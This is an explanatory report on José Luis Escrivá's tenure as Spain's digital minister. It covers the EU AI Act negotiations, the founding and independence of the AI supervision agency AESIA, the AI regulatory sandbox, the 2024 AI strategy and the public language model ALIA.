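# José Luis Escrivá and Spain's AI supervision agency, 2023–2024

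## Escrivá's path to the digital ministry and the agreement on the AI Act

José Luis Escrivá, a Spanish economist, ran Spain's digital ministry from 21 November 2023 to 6 September 2024 and then became governor of the Bank of Spain. During his tenure, the European Union finished work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets duties for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk. Negotiators settled its content in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

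In Spain, the ministry had to start AESIA, the national AI supervision agency, in A Coruña, and open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies test how their AI systems can meet the rules. It also had to fund an AI strategy that included a public language model in Spanish and the co-official languages, and seek public agreement on the limits of AI use.

### An economist takes over digital policy

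Escrivá's background was in central banking and public finance. He started in the research department of the Bank of Spain, advised the European Monetary Institute (the forerunner of the European Central Bank) in the 1990s, and headed the European Central Bank's monetary policy division from 1999 to 2004. He then spent eight years at the Spanish bank BBVA, at first as chief economist, followed by two years as representative for the Americas of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

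In February 2014 Mariano Rajoy's conservative government made Escrivá the first head of AIReF, the independent authority that checks Spain's public accounts. He stayed until January 2020, and for four of those years he also chaired the network of such authorities across the EU. Running a new supervisory body from its first day was useful experience for a minister about to start another one.

Pedro Sánchez, the Socialist prime minister, brought Escrivá into government in January 2020 as minister for inclusion, social security and migration. Escrivá's two big projects there were a national minimum income and a pension reform. He treated both as a model for AI policy on 29 January 2024, when he presented his plans to the economy committee of the lower house (Congreso de los Diputados, 2024). He reminded the deputies that both projects had looked difficult but had ended with broad support, and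 said that, as he recalled, no one had voted against the minimum income law. He then asked for three more agreements: on promoting AI and its ethical use, on the country's technological capacity, and on modernising the public administration.

Escrivá also argued like an economist. He spoke from slides and gave the deputies employment figures before discussing AI policy. Jobs had grown by 8% since the start of the pandemic, by 16% in scientific and technical professions, and at about three times the general rate in information and communications. He gave weight to studies of AI and productivity because they used randomised controlled trials, and he told the committee he was very fond of benchmarks.

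Until November 2023, Nadia Calviño's ministry handled both economic affairs and digital policy. Sánchez split the two with *Real Decreto 829/2023* (2023), published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, Spain's official gazette. The new Ministry of Digital Transformation had two state secretariats, the level directly below the minister. One handled telecommunications and digital infrastructure. The other, the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI (the State Secretariat for AI for short), was AESIA's parent body.

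The civil service stayed with the finance ministry for only another five weeks. On 29 December, Sánchez moved it to Escrivá's ministry through the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1230/2023* (2023). The ministry gained a third state secretariat, for the civil service, and became the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Civil Service. Because the old ministry ceased to exist that day, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1236/2023* (2023) formally ended Escrivá's post as its head, and he continued as head of its successor.

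Spanish law leaves the creation of ministries to the prime minister, so the merger was Sánchez's decision. Escrivá made the case for it in Congress a month later, arguing that the two fields help each other. He said that AI gives officials tools to improve public services, and that public bodies can test the technology in secure settings, win people's trust, and pass on what works to the rest of the economy. As far as he knew, no other government had put the two fields under one minister, and he thought others would probably follow.

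### What the AI Act requires, and who enforces it

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do and imposes stricter duties as the risk grows. It bans the most dangerous uses outright, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work. Companies may sell high-risk systems, but only under strict duties on matters such as data quality and technical documentation. The European Commission's *AI Act*, its public guide to the law, lists software that sorts CVs for recruiters as an example. Such software is a concern because rejected applicants often have no way to find out why it made its choice. Limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties. For example, a tool that generates pictures has to make clear that a machine made them. The Act does not regulate other systems, such as spam filters.

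The Commission's original 2021 proposal graded uses of AI by risk. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses. The Council, where the national governments sit, and the European Parliament then added a chapter on these models, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. The chapter grades the models by what they can do.

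The agreement divides supervision between Brussels and the member states along the same line. The Council of the EU's *Jogszabály a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2023), the Hungarian version of its announcement of the deal, describes a new AI Office inside the Commission to supervise the most advanced models. An AI Board of national representatives coordinates and advises. National market surveillance authorities carry out most checks on AI systems in the market, and they can penalise breaches and receive complaints from people and companies. A job applicant in Seville who thinks a recruiter's software breaks the rules would therefore complain to a Spanish authority, while the AI Office would deal with the firm that trained the underlying language model.

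The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned uses of AI, and up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. Small firms face lower ceilings.

Every member state therefore needed its own working authority. Spain's government had already approved AESIA's statute and the sandbox decree before Escrivá took office.

### The deal of December 2023

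The AI Act needed the consent of both the European Parliament and the Council. Spain held the Council's rotating six-month presidency in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated with the Parliament on behalf of all the member states' governments. Carme Artigas, who headed the State Secretariat for AI, led the Council's negotiators.

The last round of negotiations on the AI Act opened at three in the afternoon on Wednesday 6 December, according to Agence Europe, a news agency that covers the EU institutions. It ran for 22 hours, resumed on the morning of Friday 8 December, and ended shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks in all.

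General-purpose models took up much of the first sitting. France, Germany and Italy had pressed the Spanish presidency to drop binding rules for them and rely on codes of conduct. This made Artigas's position difficult, because three of the largest governments she represented wanted something the Parliament would not accept. The agreement largely followed the Parliament's approach. All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Stricter duties apply to models that could cause harm on a wide scale, and the negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 calculations in training. Providers of models above this threshold must evaluate them, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents to the Commission. The codes were kept to help providers comply with these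 duties.

On Friday the talks turned to policing and national security, where Agence Europe judged that the Council had prevailed. The Parliament had wanted a full ban on real-time remote biometric identification, in which cameras match the faces of passers-by against a database. The governments obtained exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks and for searching for victims or for suspects in a fixed list of serious crimes, subject to prior authorisation and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. They also obtained an emergency procedure that lets police use a high-risk tool before it has passed its conformity check, and they kept military and defence systems outside the law's scope.

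The Parliament did secure a longer list of bans that day than the Commission had proposed. The list covers scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, social scoring, and some forms of predictive policing.

The negotiators also disagreed about how wide the high-risk class should be. They let a supplier avoid this classification by showing that a system in a sensitive area poses no significant risk, and they exempted most open-source models. But they required organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before deploying it, and public bodies to register in an EU database the high-risk systems they use.

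Escrivá had been minister for 17 days when negotiators reached the deal. The Council's announcement and Agence Europe's report both quote Artigas, who called it "a historical achievement", and neither mentions Escrivá. This does not rule out help behind the scenes, such as a phone call between ministers, which a press release or news story would not record. But he is unlikely to have played a large part, because the governments had fixed their common position in December 2022 and the talks with the Parliament had been under way since mid-June 2023. In his opening statement to Congress seven weeks after the deal, Escrivá credited Spain with having led the regulation during its presidency and did not present it as his own work.

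On 27 December, less than three weeks after the deal, the cabinet ended Artigas's term as state secretary. She had been the ministry's lead negotiator, and the lawyers had not yet finished the text. Escrivá proposed and signed the order, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1223/2023* (2023), which thanks her for her services in the usual formula and gives no reason for ending her term.

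"We already have a European regulation," Escrivá told the deputies in January, although the Act had not yet been adopted. The Parliament voted for it on 13 March 2024 and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May. The Act is dated 13 June and appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July. Belgium had taken over the presidency on 1 January, so Spain took part in this phase as one of 27 governments, without the power to set the agenda that it had held in December. It is unclear whether Escrivá pressed for anything in particular during those months. The political agreement predated his involvement, and his own record on the Act has to rest on what his ministry did to prepare Spain for it.

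### A calendar that moved

The Act applies in stages. When Escrivá left for the Bank of Spain in September 2024, it had been in force for five weeks, and companies did not yet have to comply with any of it. The first bans took effect in February 2025. Rules for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their authorities. Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products were due to apply in August 2027.

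The EU then changed the timetable. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI (traced by the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to take effect.

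| Rules | Start date as adopted in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| General-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities | 2 August 2025 | In force |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
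| At least one regulatory sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | Not in the Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |

*AB, yüksek riskli yapay zeka kurallarını erteledi* (Şeker, 2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, gives the new dates for high-risk systems and sandboxes. The sandbox deadline matters for Spain, which had set out to have a sandbox years before the law required it.

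The EU explains the delay in the recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). One cause was that technical standards, which tell companies in practical terms how to meet their duties, were slow to arrive. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August, as European Parliament Research notes. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

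The other cause was that many member states had not set up their supervisory arrangements in time. Spain had begun this work before member states were required to, and it was still unfinished when Escrivá inherited it.

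## Setting up the supervision agency and the sandbox

When Escrivá took over the ministry in November 2023, AESIA had a statute, a home city and a promised building, but no governing council, director or staff.

Nadia Calviño's ministry had done the preparation. The cabinet picked A Coruña as the agency's seat in December 2022, under a procedure for spreading state bodies around the country, and the city's offer of a building counted in its favour. On 22 August 2023 the cabinet approved the agency's statute, published in the official gazette (BOE) as *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023). The government used an urgent procedure because it wanted a supervisor ready before the AI Act required one.

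Under the statute, AESIA advises, trains, inspects and fines, and it can run a voluntary certification scheme with a quality seal for AI systems. The health and labour authorities keep their existing powers in their own fields. AESIA may examine an AI system that a public administration uses, even if no one has complained, and issue a binding report on whether the system can stay in use. For private systems, it could give only non-binding opinions until the EU rules took effect.

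### A council, a director and a building

The statute took effect on 3 September 2023. It gave the government three months to form the governing council, which then had to appoint the director at its first session. The ministry announced the members in December, according to the trade news site ESMARTCITY. Carme Artigas chaired the council because the head of the State Secretariat for AI is automatically AESIA's president. Most of the others were civil servants, including Carlos Escudero, who ran computing for the social security system in the ministry that Escrivá had just left. The only outside expert was Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher who directs the ELLIS Alicante foundation.

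The council planned to set the requirements for the director's job and invite applications before appointing anyone, although the statute's timetable did not allow time for this. The ministry announced the plan while Artigas was still AESIA's president, so the open competition was not her successor's idea. Escrivá was already minister by then, and it is unclear whether he or Artigas proposed the competition.

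Artigas lost the presidency of AESIA when the cabinet ended her term as state secretary on 27 December. Mayte Ledo succeeded her in both posts and oversaw the rest of the competition, which drew 106 applicants. A committee of experts advised Ledo on the applicants' technical and academic experience in AI, management skills, knowledge of law and ethics, and professional contacts. In June 2024 the council appointed Ignasi Belda on her proposal. Belda, a computer engineer with doctorates in AI and technology law, had run the Parc Científic de Barcelona, a public science park, according to ESMARTCITY. He had a strong record in research and management, but the ministry mentioned no experience of supervising companies.

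AESIA got its director about six months later than the statute required. An open competition was probably worth some delay, since the ministry would otherwise have chosen the director itself. But the statute makes the director responsible for hiring, so recruiting staff had to wait too.

The building took longer. The city was due to hand over La Terraza, a well-known building in the Méndez Núñez gardens, when the cabinet approved the statute in August 2023, but the parties didn't sign the agreement until 18 June 2024.

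### The five missions of June 2024

Escrivá and Ledo presented AESIA in A Coruña the next day, while Belda represented the agency at an AI Board meeting in Brussels. The prime minister's office published an account of the event (La Moncloa's *Escrivá*, 2024) and the slides (La Moncloa's *AESIA*), which together set out five missions for the agency.

AESIA was to be a "think & do tank" that follows trends in AI, informs the public and encourages debate about what the technology should be allowed to decide. It was to carry out Spain's supervisory tasks under the AI Act, including checking high-risk systems such as those used for recruitment, staff promotion and credit scoring. It would coordinate with the EU's AI Office and the other national authorities so that each country interprets the rules in the same way. It was also to promote innovation, partly through sandboxes for particular sectors,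 and to argue for minimum global standards in international forums.

This is a wide remit for an agency with only one notable employee. Only the second and third missions are supervision in the ordinary sense. The innovation mission could conflict with them, because the agency may find it awkward to penalise a company it has helped to develop a product. But hardly anyone had experience of applying the Act in 2024, and a supervisor learns faster by working with developers than by waiting for complaints.

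The promises for the following months were more concrete. Workers would finish fitting out La Terraza that summer, and AESIA would start recruiting its general secretary and heads of division within weeks. It would then recruit civil servants and other employees and start a programme for recent graduates. Escrivá's slides gave no staffing target, only the aim of reaching a "critical mass".

Escrivá left for the Bank of Spain in September. AESIA's staff began work in temporary premises in February 2025, when Óscar López was minister. By September 2026 the agency had its seat in La Terraza, according to *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026), a report in the Galician technology magazine Código Cero. AESIA had just hosted officials from Poland and Lithuania as part of an EU project to help the three countries apply the AI Act. The visit was a reasonable result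 for the coordination mission, although it came two years after the presentation.

AESIA also started without its own budget. Under the statute, the ministry pays the agency's costs until parliament approves a budget for it. Parliament passed no new state budget for 2024, so this arrangement probably lasted for the rest of Escrivá's term.

The Congreso de los Diputados agenda for 30 April 2026 lists Alberto Gago as AESIA's director, so Belda held the post for less than two years.

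### How independent is AESIA?

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. Under its statute, AESIA has "technical independence", based on the training, professionalism and responsibility of its staff, and acts with full autonomy.

However, the digital ministry holds five of the nine votes on AESIA's council: the state secretary's and those of four representatives. A simple majority is enough, so the ministry can carry any decision by itself. The minister appoints the council's members. The council can appoint or dismiss the director only on the state secretary's proposal, and the statute gives the director no fixed term. The director must also follow the ministry's guidelines in running the agency.

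Escrivá had previously headed the fiscal authority AIReF, whose president serves a single six-year term and can be appointed only with the backing of a congressional committee. Another royal decree could have given AESIA's director similar protection, but Escrivá seems to have kept the arrangement he inherited.

Escrivá's slides listed an evaluation of ALIA, the public language model that the ministry was funding, among AESIA's next steps. If Belda's staff had found serious faults in the model, they would have answered to a council whose chair ran the department promoting it. They could have felt pressure even if no one gave an improper order.

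In the government's defence, the slides presented the evaluation as a way to develop good practice, in coordination with the European AI Office. The AI Office also enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so AESIA could not have cleared ALIA of a breach. The more likely danger was that AESIA would write a lenient report and that companies and other public bodies would take it as a mark of quality.

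López's ministry gave a fuller answer in its 2026 bill on AI governance. The Act requires supervisors with special guarantees of independence for law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. The bill's explanatory text, in Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), cites this requirement as the reason for assigning supervision of AI in border control to the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, and of AI in the courts to the General Council of the Judiciary. The government apparently did not think that AESIA met the stricter standard.

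For most other high-risk systems, only the general requirement applies, and the Act does not prohibit a ministry from housing the supervisor. AESIA can probably meet that requirement when it checks a private recruiter's software. It is a much less convincing check on the government's own systems, which are the ones on which the statute lets it issue binding reports.

### The power to fine and the bill that ran out of time

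The Act sets ceilings for fines but requires each member state to write its own penalty rules, and Spain's were still only a bill in 2026. The government itself called these rules indispensable for making companies comply. AESIA's legal basis for issuing fines is therefore weaker than El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) suggests when it reports that the agency has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. It is unclear whether AESIA has fined anyone, but a company that received a fine would have had an obvious ground for appeal.

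The bill moved slowly for a measure that the government had labelled urgent. The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025, as ESMARTCITY (2025) reported, and sent the final version to Congress on 26 May 2026. It would have divided supervision among several bodies, with AESIA covering whatever the others did not. This is how the bill's explanatory text and the government's slides, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), share out the main areas:

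| Area | Proposed supervisor |
|---|---|
| Border control; biometric identification and categorisation | AEPD |
| Administration of justice | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Financial sector | Bank of Spain |
| Securities markets | CNMV, the stock market regulator |
| Insurance | Directorate General for Insurance and Pension Funds |
| High-risk uses with no other designated supervisor | AESIA |

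This is narrower than the role Escrivá had described two years earlier, when he gave credit scoring in his slides as an example of what AESIA would supervise. Under the bill, a bank's credit-scoring system would have come under the Bank of Spain, which he now heads. The change follows the Act, which gives financial supervisors a role in overseeing AI in their sector. In return, AESIA would have been able to step in temporarily for certain product-safety authorities that reported a lack of resources, and the government described it in its slides as the "arbiter" of the whole system.

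The bill also worried the top data protection authority, the AEPD, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026), which quoted a warning that society "must be vigilant". The concern carries some weight because the AEPD itself would have had to supervise some of the most intrusive uses of AI.

Deputies had until 30 June to propose amendments. The bill was still before parliament in August, when the documentation service of the Congreso de los Diputados compiled a dossier on it. Parliament was then dissolved, and Spain held an election on 29 November 2026. All pending bills lapsed, including 89 government bills, as the transparency foundation Civio explains in *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026). The AI bill was almost certainly one of them, because it needed an absolute majority in Congress and then Senate passage, and September was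 too short for both. If anyone reintroduces the bill, the new parliament will have to start again. Sixteen months after the EU deadline for naming national authorities, Spain still has no law that settles who supervises what.

### How the sandbox works

The sandbox also had rules but was not yet running when Escrivá took office. The cabinet had approved the rules two weeks earlier, on 7 November 2023, in *Real Decreto 817/2023* (BOE, 2023). It was then a caretaker cabinet, which Spanish law limits to routine business unless it can show urgency or a general interest. The government argued that the sandbox had to start quickly, so the decree took effect the day after publication. It allowed the ministry to invite companies to apply, as ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that week.

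The sandbox was meant to show what the duties for high-risk systems involve in practice, and to turn the lessons into guides for everyone else, especially small and medium-sized companies. Developers of general-purpose systems and foundation models could apply too. Applicants could be companies or public bodies, but they had to be resident or permanently established in Spain, or belong to a group with a Spanish lead member. An organisation that used an AI system but hadn't developed it could join only with the developer. The decree excluded military systems and most of the practices that the EU was about to ban, such as social scoring.

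Take a small company in Valencia whose software estimates whether people will repay a loan. Its system counts as high-risk because a wrong score can cost someone a mortgage. The company would go through the sandbox as follows:

1. The State Secretariat for AI publishes a call, and the company has at most 20 working days to apply. It submits a technical report on the system and a declaration that it complies with data protection law.
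2. Officials assess the application. They look at how innovative the system is, how much it affects society, and how well the company can explain its results. The software must be close to ready for the market, and being a small company counts in the applicant's favour. Officials also want a mix of systems, so a second credit scorer might lose out to a medical device.
3. If the company gets a place, it receives draft guides and technical specifications and starts adapting its software. It might check whether its data on past loans contain too few young borrowers or recent immigrants to score them fairly. It would also record how the system reaches each score, and make sure that a loan officer can understand and overrule it.
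4. The company then assesses its own compliance. The assessment covers the system itself, the company's quality management, its technical documentation and its plan for monitoring the software after sale.
5. Throughout, the company tells the ministry where the guides are unclear or unworkable. The ministry revises them and publishes the final versions for all companies.

A bank that uses the software could take part alongside the company and would be well placed to test whether its loan officers actually overrule bad scores.

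The company mainly gains knowledge. It learns early what the law will require, gets officials' help in interpreting it, and has a chance to influence the guides that its competitors will use. It receives no money and must commit staff time. Its self-assessment has no legal force outside the sandbox, so a good result would not count as a certificate under the AI Act or replace any approval the product needs under other laws. The final AI Act offers more to participants in the sandboxes that it requires member states to set up. They can use the documents from the exercise as evidence of compliance. Authorities also may not fine them under the Act if they followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, a protection that would matter to a small lender with few lawyers.

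### Thirteen months without a call

The first call opened in December 2024, 13 months after the decree and three months after Escrivá left. It is unclear why his ministry did not open one before he left. The delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency the previous cabinet had claimed.

One likely reason is that the decree was out of date within a month. It used the text that the Council had agreed in November 2022, which the Brussels deal of December 2023 then changed. Companies that tested their systems against the old text might have had to redo some of the work. The official version of the Act appeared only in July 2024, when Escrivá had less than two months left in office.

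Staffing may also have contributed to the delay. The power to open a call belonged to the state secretary, and a new one took over seven weeks after the decree. Escrivá's slides of June 2024 listed creating an "innovation sandbox" among AESIA's next steps, but the agency had almost nobody to run one. The decree did not require AESIA's involvement, so the ministry could have gone ahead without it. It was sensible to wait for the final text of the Act, but the ministry could have prepared the call in the spring, when the content was already settled, and opened it in July.

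López's ministry selected 12 systems for the sandbox in April 2025. In December 2025 AESIA published 16 guides based on the exercise, on subjects such as risk management, human oversight, data quality and technical documentation, together with a manual of checklists. The guides were the main result promised in the decree, and they came out well before the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply. When the cabinet sent its AI bill to Congress in May 2026, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) called the sandbox a satisfactory experience that had put Spain ahead of its European obligation. Spain was ahead even with the lost year, since the other member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

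## The 2024 AI strategy and the public language model ALIA

AESIA and the sandbox were set up to apply the rules. A separate plan, the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024, covered funding for building and using AI. The cabinet approved it on 14 May 2024 at Escrivá's proposal.

Spain's existing AI strategy dated from 2020, and the government had paid for much of it from the Recovery Plan, its programme for spending EU pandemic recovery money. Escrivá kept the research projects, university chairs and language programmes already under way. In the *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), his Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service argued that large language models had advanced so fast since 2020 that Spain needed more computing power and a model of its own.

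The plan has three axes, or broad aims, and eight "levers", or areas of action. Four levers build capacity in supercomputing, data centres, language models and skilled people. Three promote AI in the public sector, AI in private companies, and cybersecurity. The final axis, on trustworthy AI, has one lever, AESIA's work.

### Old money and new money

The government gave two totals for its spending on AI. The first, €600 million, covered programmes that largely predated Escrivá. More than half of this, €317 million, went to regional technology networks and the public purchase of innovative products. Another €105 million supported 217 projects in companies, and €25.8 million paid for 23 university chairs. The ministry listed these sums as budget execution in April 2024, but it also called them "mobilised", which can include commitments as well as payments.

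The second total was €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025, on top of the €600 million, according to the press release, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024). These were the main items:

| Measure | Planned money | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| More AI capacity for the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer | €55–90 million | End of 2025 |
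| Spanish Supercomputing Network | €5 million | End of 2024 |
| ALIA: text collections, models and evaluation | €10.1 million | First model in summer 2024 |
| Scholarships and training | €160 million | End of 2025 |
| Continuing existing projects; specialised models for industry | €300 million | End of 2025 |
| AI in central government | €21 million | End of 2024 |
| AI products for small firms (Kit Digital) | Up to €350 million | End of 2024 |
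| Advice for small firms (Kit Consulting) | Up to €300 million | End of 2024 |
| Investment in AI companies (Next Tech fund) | €400 million | Mid-2026 |

The items total about €1.6 billion if every programme reaches its ceiling. Roughly two thirds of that was for companies, through the two kits and Next Tech. ALIA, which got most of the attention, accounted for less than 1%.

Not all of this was new money. Kit Digital already existed, and the Next Tech share was a tenth of a fund that could reach €4 billion. Next Tech also invests in companies instead of giving them grants, so the state might get some of that money back. It is unclear how much of the €1.5 billion the government had spent by the end of 2025.

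### Computers, people and small firms

MareNostrum 5 belongs to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre. It cost €151 million and was one of the three most powerful machines in the EU's shared network when the cabinet approved the strategy. The upgrade was meant to raise its capacity by about half. Spain had used its supercomputers mainly for research until then, but Escrivá promised companies 20% of MareNostrum 5, the most that new EU rules would allow.

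Of the €160 million for talent, €120 million was for scholarships in AI and other digital technologies, such as robotics and cybersecurity. Another €30 million was specifically for AI training, and the remaining €10 million was to help public research centres turn their AI research into products.

In 2022, only 9.4% of Spanish companies with 10 to 49 employees used AI, compared with 41.2% of those with 250 or more. A furniture maker with 30 employees, for example, could use Kit Consulting to find out where AI would help, and then Kit Digital to buy software that analyses its sales. The ministry thought Kit Consulting could reach 15,000 firms, which works out at an average of up to €20,000 each.

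Escrivá's proposals for data centres relied more on rules than on funding. An EU directive that Spain was writing into national law requires centres above 500 kilowatts to publish data on their energy and water use. The ministry also planned a quality seal for efficient centres that run on renewable energy, and operators with the seal would get faster permits. The deadline for these rules was the end of 2024, after Escrivá had left the ministry.

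### Why build a public model?

Escrivá gave two reasons for ALIA at the press conference after the cabinet meeting, according to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). He wanted a model trained on enough text in Spanish and the co-official languages, and he wanted high standards of openness about the training data. He did not think existing models offered either. ALIA was meant to reduce bias and give companies and public bodies a better base for their own applications, not to replace those models.

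According to the ministry, Spanish usually made up less than 5% of the training text of large models, while Spanish and the co-official languages were to make up more than 20% of ALIA's. The low percentage alone doesn't prove that models have too little Spanish text, because 5% of ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) is still 500 billion. Spanish also has almost 600 million speakers, which gives commercial developers a strong reason to serve it well. By November 2026, more than 19,000 open AI models were labelled as Spanish (Instituto Cervantes, *Más de 19.000 modelos abiertos de inteligencia artificial están etiquetados en español*, 2026). The label doesn't guarantee quality, but developers are clearly not ignoring the language. The argument for increasing a language's share is much stronger for Galician and Basque, which have far fewer speakers and far less text online.

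The government could instead have bought commercial services, which would have given it the most capable models immediately. But it would have depended on suppliers that are mostly outside Europe, and a hospital or court could not have checked what the models were trained on. Commercial services might also have cost more. OSOR's *Case Study on ALIA* (2026), by the EU's observatory for open-source software, cites research finding that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, though this supports open models in general rather than ALIA in particular.

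The other option was to adapt an open model, such as Meta's Llama, by continuing its training on Basque or Galician text. An adapted model keeps the original's general abilities and takes far less computing to train than a new one. The ministry planned to build some of the smaller ALIA models this way. But Meta has not published Llama's full training data, so an adapted Llama would have failed Escrivá's test of openness.

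Openness is a better reason than language for training a model from scratch. If language had been the only aim, adapting an existing model would probably have been better value. López's state secretary for AI, María González Veracruz, later gave two more reasons, technological sovereignty and Spanish talent. Both are reasonable aims but hard to measure, and a model can serve them without being especially good.

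The ministry also limited its risk by setting aside more for text collections (€3.4 million) than for the foundation models themselves (€2.2 million). Another €3 million was for specialised models and €1.5 million for evaluation. Other developers can use good Basque or Galician text in their own models, so the text collections should keep their value even when ALIA is out of date.

### How the Barcelona centre built ALIA

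Escrivá's strategy built on earlier work. Spain had adopted a plan for language technology in 2015, and research centres in Barcelona, Alicante, the Basque Country and Santiago de Compostela were already working together in a network called ILENIA. The centres had much of the text they needed. The strategy added a family of larger models under one name and an agreement that brought in the Royal Spanish Academy, the academies of the co-official languages and the National Library.

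He also sought help from industry, and in April 2024 he signed a memorandum of understanding with Darío Gil, IBM's head of research, at the prime minister's offices. According to Newsbook, it had five principles. The two sides would promote large and small language models in Spanish and the co-official languages, and work together on a generative AI platform built on open-source tools. They would also encourage responsible use by public bodies and small firms, support AI developers, and use AI to find new materials for the semiconductor industry. The memorandum set out areas for cooperation and was not a contract to build a model. BSC trained the main ALIA model on its own supercomputer with software from Nvidia, and it is unclear what IBM contributed to it.

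That model, ALIA-40B, has 40.4 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *ALIA-40b Model Card*, the developers collected text in 35 European languages, along with computer code. More than half came from a large archive of web pages, and the rest included laws, court orders, parliamentary records and scientific papers. For the first part of the training, they then halved the English text and the code and doubled the Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque by using the same texts twice as often. This gave those languages more weight but added no new information.

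Spanish and the co-official languages made up around 20% of the training text, according to *ALIA and foundational models*, a page on the government's data portal, datos.gob.es. That is close to the share Escrivá had promised.

BSC used up to 2,048 Nvidia processors at once to train the model on 9.37 trillion tokens. That is more than 200 tokens per parameter, while OSOR gives the usual range as 10 to 20. Training this long is expensive, but it makes a fairly small model more capable, and a town hall can run a small model more cheaply than a big one.

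By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six calculations per parameter per token. For ALIA-40B that comes to about 2.3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a quarter of the 10^25 threshold for the AI Act's stricter duties on general-purpose models.

The €10.1 million does not seem to include the cost of the supercomputer, which the state was paying for separately, so it is a poor guide to what a company would have to spend on a similar model.

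BSC has published the model and its training scripts under a licence that allows commercial use, and it lists the sources of the text. The texts come under many licences, and anyone who wants the document detailing them must email BSC. Users can still learn far more about ALIA's training than about a typical commercial model's, so Escrivá largely got the openness he wanted.

### A summer model that arrived in January

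The government gave inconsistent release dates from the start. On the day of the cabinet meeting, the slides in La Moncloa's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) promised a foundation model "in summer", the ministry's press release promised first results at the end of summer, and the English summary of Escrivá's press conference said the models would come after summer.

Pedro Sánchez presented the first ALIA models on 20 January 2025, four and a half months after Escrivá left. El Periódico de Ceuta noted that the €10.1 million dated from Escrivá's time and reported that Sánchez had promised a further €150 million for AI in companies.

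ALIA-40B was not finished even then. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's launch statement, *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure*, the center had been training the model for more than eight months and had processed 6.9 trillion of a planned 9.2 trillion tokens. Training must therefore have begun by about May 2024, when the cabinet approved the strategy, so a summer release of this model was never realistic.

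The January version was also a base model, which continues a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. If someone asks a base model to summarise a letter from the tax office, it may write more of the letter instead. BSC warned that the model's output could be biased or unsafe and strongly recommended further training before using it in a real service. According to ESMARTCITY, the models had AESIA's verification at their launch, although the agency's staff only started work the following month.

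Escrivá's strategy had promised versions of ALIA that follow instructions by the end of 2024. The 40-billion-parameter version came out on 17 December 2025 (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA*, 2025). This delay of about a year mattered more than the first one, because most companies and public bodies need a model that can answer questions.

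The strategy also planned models with 70 billion parameters and, after the MareNostrum upgrade, 170 billion. In June 2026, OSOR still described ALIA-40B as the best-known model in the family and did not mention either of the larger ones.

### How good is ALIA, and who uses it?

In its own tests, reported in the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), BSC's language technology team found its models of 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters competitive with open models of similar size. That is a modest standard, since it leaves out the larger models that a company might choose instead. *From SALAMANDRA to SALAMANDRATA* (2025) describes the ALIA-funded models that BSC entered in a 2025 machine translation competition. It is unclear how well ALIA-40B does in independent tests.

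OSOR is sympathetic to the project and based its study partly on an interview with the State Secretariat for AI. It concedes that ALIA does not match the largest commercial models in general ability, and it advises the government to explain which uses the model suits. It adds that balancing data quality, licences and fair coverage of many languages remains difficult.

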